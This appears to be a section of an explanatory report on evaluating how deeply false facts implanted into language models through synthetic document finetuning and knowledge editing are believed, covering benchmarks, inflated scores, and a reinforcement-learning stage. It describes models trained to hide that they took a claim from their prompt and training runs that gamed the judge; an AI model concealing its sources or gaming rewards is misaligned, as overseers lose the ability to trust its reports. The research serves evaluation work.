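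Ideally, the repeated runs would use new documents as well as new seeds, since one batch may support the fact more clearly than another. At Slocum and colleagues' price of about $80 per fact, a second set of documents for all 24 facts would cost roughly $1,900, plus the cost of training. A cheaper option is to repeat a few facts from each category and use the variation between those runs to widen the margins for the rest.

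## Why can a high score on a single question mislead?

The simplest test of an implanted fact is to ask the model about it, but the model could answer "450°F" because it memorised a phrase, because the number is in its prompt, or because training changed much of what it represents about baking. Researchers who edited models' knowledge ran into this problem before SDF existed.

### From recalling an edit to reasoning with it

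Early knowledge editing dealt with single statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. An edit might change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. Two well-known methods were ROME and its extension MEMIT, on which AlphaEdit, used in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, is based. Another method, MEND, trained a separate network to make the edits.

Researchers usually reported three scores. Efficacy measured whether the model completed the edited sentence with the new object, paraphrasing measured whether it still did so when the sentence was reworded, and specificity measured whether unrelated facts had stayed the same. A model edited to place the Louvre in another city could do well on all three and still tell visitors to get there by the Paris Métro.

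Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models also get right what should follow from an edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits according to the paper's breakdown (the abstract says 5,000), with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The table shows the six kinds of question for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

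| Kind of question | Example | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition with facts about the new object | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Includes Carminowe's profession |
| Composition with facts about another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Includes Carminowe |
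| Another name for the subject | Who are the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The team tested only edits that had already passed the direct question, so the direct score was necessarily 100%. They also dropped any test question that the model couldn't answer before the edit. Even so, the three editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy on the remaining questions.

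The models scored at least 86.8% in every setting when questions used another name for the subject. Questions that required an inference were much harder. On GPT-2, ROME averaged 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition. Failure didn't usually mean that the old fact had survived. In a sample of ROME's failures on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, only about a fifth of the answers gave the old fact, and the rest were evasive, wrong or irrelevant.

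A model can work out the consequences of a claim that it is only imagining, which limits what tests of those consequences can establish. When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", LLaMA scored 29 points higher than when they edited it with ROME. In later work, prompted and pretending models also scored high.

#### Direct scores that were too generous

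Later studies found problems with the direct score. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) concludes that artificial test conditions had inflated published results. For example, researchers often used the same prompt to make an edit and to test it. SDF avoids that problem because its documents aren't written as questions and answers. But Slocum and colleagues also tried training on synthetic conversations, including one in which the assistant recommends 450°F to someone planning a course for apprentice chefs. After such training, a question about oven temperatures is much closer to what the model was trained on.

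Another weakness was that studies typically counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one, as *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) explains. Suppose an edit is meant to replace "Paris" with "Rome", and the model then gives "Rome" a probability of 2% and "Paris" 1%. The edit passes, although the model would hardly ever write "Rome". *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that after 1,000 edits with MEND, the success rate was 51.5% by probability but 1.8% when the model had to write the answer itself.

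Some tests go further and supply the target answer word by word, checking each time whether the model would have predicted the next word. *CRANE* (2026) describes a model given a picture of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, with an edit that called the building "Brasenose College, Oxford". The model scored almost perfectly on this kind of test, which is unsurprising because anyone who has just read "Brasenose College" can guess that "Oxford" comes next. When the model reasoned and answered freely, it identified the building as the UNAM library and rejected the edit.

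*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* added negated versions of the edits and questions. If an edit puts the Louvre in Rome, the model should not complete "The Louvre is not in" with "Rome". The editing methods scored very high when the edit and the question matched. The paper concludes from the mismatched pairs, where only one of the two was negated, that most of this success came from shortcuts. A model may have learned only to produce "Rome" after "Louvre", whatever the sentence means.

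### Repetition and integration

SDF can produce the same gap between reciting a fact and using it. Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of their 40,000 documents, which at the lowest setting were all paraphrases of the universe context. More diversity hardly changed scores on direct questions but greatly improved scores on tests of wider use.

A likely reason is that each paraphrase of the cake story links 450°F to the same few things, such as professional bakers and frozen butter. A varied set might also include an oven manual, a bakery's electricity bill and a safety leaflet, which link the temperature to many other things. Answering the direct question requires only the link that every paraphrase repeats, so a team that judged its documents by direct questions alone would conclude that variety made no difference.

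Variety may not explain all of the improvement in this experiment. The lowest setting also differs from the others in form, and the team found separately that documents work better than plain expository text even when the amount of text is equal. Varied documents also give the model practice at raising the claim in many settings, so some of the improvement may come from greater salience. The main point holds in either case, because the direct questions did not detect the difference.

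*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found an even sharper divide when it used SDF to train models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training changed the sentiment of the models' answers to closely related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour on downstream tasks. These results don't contradict Slocum and colleagues' finding that models use implanted facts widely, because an attitude towards an industry may spread differently from a specific claim about an oven.

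A change in belief can also spread too far. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, the smaller Llama model consistently shifted its related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. The larger model kept its control beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones. Asking only about the implanted claim would miss both problems.

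A high direct score may only reflect a reflex created by training, in which a keyword such as "cake" triggers the false answer. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding up to ten unrelated, provocative clauses to each question. The SDF models kept giving the implanted answer. This rules out a reflex that any distraction would disrupt, but the questions still contained the keyword, so a stronger reflex would have produced the same result.

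### The same facts in different formats

Even questions about the fact itself can give different results. Slocum and colleagues got similar scores from open-ended and two-option questions, but they found much weaker belief in egregious facts when they used Context Comparison, which gives the model full descriptions of both worlds.

The agreement between the other two formats helps to explain why. A two-option question already shows the model the true answer, so seeing "350°F" is evidently not enough to bring the old knowledge back. Context Comparison adds several paragraphs of detail and asks the model to reason. The amount of reasoning seems to matter little, since letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer on this test barely reduced its belief, although only two of the six facts in that experiment were egregious. The detail is the more likely cause, because a full account of a world with inverse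 cube gravity gives the model many more chances to detect a conflict with its other knowledge.

Context Comparison scores also depend on more than belief. When the team rewrote the training documents in everyday language, scores fell on some tests, especially this one. They suggest that the technical language of the universe contexts may be the cause. A model could therefore lose points because the description of its implanted fact is written in an unfamiliar style.

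A question can also be badly written. One example statement that Slocum and colleagues print for their truth probe names the inverse square law but gives the inverse cube formula. Nobody could interpret a result that depended on that item alone. The team used 40 questions per fact for the probe's two-option test, so one error would have had little effect.

### A model that uses and rejects the same law

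The clearest example of conflicting results is a Llama model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r³

The true law has r² in place of r³. Suppose that someone weighs 800 newtons on the Earth's surface, which is one Earth radius from the planet's centre. At two Earth radii, the two laws give

- inverse square: 800 / 2² = 200 newtons
- inverse cube: 800 / 2³ = 100 newtons

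The answer to a physics problem like this one shows which law the model used, without anyone having to ask it whether the cube law is true. The SDF model used the cube law in its physics problems. Implanted beliefs about gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets, a question only distantly related to the formula. But when the team gave the model a text that stated the cube law and asked what was false in it, the model correctly identified the law as false.

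The model had probably kept both laws and used one or the other depending on the task. Solving a physics problem requires a formula, and training had made the cube law the easiest to recall. A request for criticism makes the model look for errors, and the cube law is easy to spot because it conflicts with so much other physics.

However, the request is also a leading question, because it states that another model with false beliefs wrote the text. Even a model that fully accepted the cube law would have to object to something. A useful control would give the SDF model the same instruction with a text containing the correct inverse square law. If the model called that law false just as often, its rejection of the cube law would mean little. The leading question can't fully explain the rejection, though, because the SDF model trained on the Kansas story was given the same request and still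 failed to find the falsehood.

A model's score can also depend on who it is told wrote the text. In a related experiment, the team asked models to criticise an answer that agreed with the implanted fact. In some cases, the models were better at finding the falsehood when told that another model had written the answer than when told they had written it themselves.

No single one of these results should be treated as the model's real belief. The physics problems are a good guide to how the model would behave as a tutor, and the critique is a good guide to how it would behave as a reviewer. The training would look successful in a paper that reported only the physics problems and unsuccessful in one that reported only the critique.

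### Answers that cite the prompt

When the claim is in the prompt, a model can score high just by following instructions. For example, Sutradhar and Roger trained a prompt-conditioned version of Qwen3.6-27B that acted on the claim in about 90% of its answers. That rate falls to at most 20% when answers that cite the prompt are not counted, so at least 70 of every 90 answers that acted on the claim (78%) cited the prompt.

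The 20% shouldn't be read as the exact share of answers that reflect belief, because it may leave some out. People often name a source they trust, and "according to the encyclopaedia" doesn't imply doubt. For an invented event after the model's knowledge cutoff, the prompt is the only source the model has. The 90% isn't exact either, because it counts many answers from a model that may only be complying.

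The form of the claim also affects how often a model cites it. The smaller Qwen3-8B acted on new claims without naming the prompt 77% of the time when the tag contained a single sentence. The rate fell to about 40% when the same claims appeared as news articles or policy documents. A longer text may look more like something the user supplied for the model to consult.

Training on short questions and answers made the problem worse. Sutradhar and Roger added examples whose brief answers agreed with the false claim. An early version raised the rate of acting on the claim to 90%, but the model also cited the prompt more often. A larger trial of short answers didn't improve the belief rate. They explain that the examples contain no reasoning, so the model doesn't learn to use the claim in longer tasks.

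Another early attempt used training examples that went straight to an answer without backtracking. Many of these examples contained correct reasoning but switched to the false answer at the end without explanation. A judge that saw only the final answers would have counted them as belief.

### Training against the measure

To stop the model from citing its prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn a reward.

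1. They put a false claim in the tag and asked the model a direct or indirect question about it.
2. The model produced eight responses to each prompt.
3. A judge read each response in full, including the reasoning. The reward was 1 if the model acted as if the claim were true and never named the tag or system prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise.
4. Training made the responses with higher rewards more likely.

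They also mixed in ordinary requests and rewarded the model for answering these as the original model would.

The score rose as intended. Before this stage, Qwen3-8B and Llama acted on about 55% of claims from two public datasets, one of them RippleEdits, without citing the prompt. Afterward, the rate was between 74% and 100% for the three models tested.

Two different changes in a model would earn the same reward. Before training, the model might write "the provided facts state that Netflix was founded in 1998" and reason from there. Afterwards, it might write only that Netflix was founded in 1998. It may now treat the date as its own knowledge, or it may have learned to leave out the reference to the provided facts. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this and warn that training against one of their measures of belief depth makes the results harder to trust.

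Their failed runs show how easily a model can score well without meeting the goal. The run that rewarded indirect references to the prompt produced many of them, and removing that credit brought the rate of belief without citation back to about 54%. Another run raised the rate on new claims from 6% to 90%, but the model also drifted from its original behaviour when there was no tag. Adding more ordinary requests, answered by the original model, corrected this.

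Testing on new claims and new kinds of question ruled out memorised answers, but not a general habit of concealing the source, which would carry over to any question. Better evidence comes from tests where concealing the source doesn't raise the score, such as the push-back test, whose judge looks only at the model's final conclusion. Reinforcement learning raised that score by only 8 points, which could be chance. On questions that assumed the true version of the fact, the model did slightly worse than before. The Jacobian lens wasn't part of the reward either, but its readings were already close to zero and could hardly improve. Reinforcement learning therefore probably did more to reduce how often the model cited the source than to deepen its belief.

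Choosing prompts or training recipes by their score has a similar but weaker effect. The remedy in both cases is to keep some tests out of training and selection and base claims about belief depth on those tests.

### When one question is enough

Single-question measures are still useful despite these problems, partly because a two-option question needs neither a long answer nor a judge. Sutradhar and Roger used simple questions to compare models trained on nine different numbers of facts, with 100 test facts. Their three tests of wider use have 22 questions per fact, so running those instead would have produced 9 × 100 × 22 = 19,800 longer answers to judge.

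A low score on an easy question is also informative, because a model that can't state a claim when asked is unlikely to use it in a recipe or defend it in a debate. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* left MEND out of its main comparison after the 1.8% result, and more elaborate tests of it would have added little.

Direct questions can also reveal some weaknesses in training on their own. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed but cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, so the model saw each one many times. For the claim that programmers skip code below an "ignore" comment, the score on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%.

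Low scores are more informative than high ones. Suppose a team tries 100 training recipes, of which 30 produce deep belief, 40 produce shallow belief and 30 fail.

| Result of the recipe | Recipes | High score on the direct question | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| Shallow belief | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Failure | 30 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 34 |

(The fractions are averages over many such sets of recipes.)

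Before the test, a recipe has a 30% chance of producing deep belief. A low score cuts this to 1.5 / 34, or about 4%. A high score raises it only to 28.5 / 66, or 43%, because shallow beliefs usually pass too. Suppose the team then gives the 66 high-scoring recipes a harder test. If 80% of the deep beliefs pass, along with 20% of the shallow ones and none of the failed implants, about 30 recipes remain, and 76% of those produce deep belief. The direct question was still worth asking, because the team didn't have to run the harder test on the other 34 recipes.

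On a hard test, a high score is more informative than a low one. A model that still prefers an implanted fact after reading a full account of the truth has passed a test that many shallow beliefs fail. If the model scores low, it may still use the fact when it isn't shown the truth.

One measure is therefore enough to discard a recipe that hasn't taught the model the claim at all. One measure can also be enough if it closely matches the intended use. For instance, if a tester only needs a model to name a false date when asked, they don't need to test whether the date affects its Fermi estimates.

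A direct question works for tuning as long as its score rises and falls with the scores on the other tests. It didn't in the experiment with varied documents, so a team that tunes this way should run the other tests from time to time, and always before choosing a final recipe.
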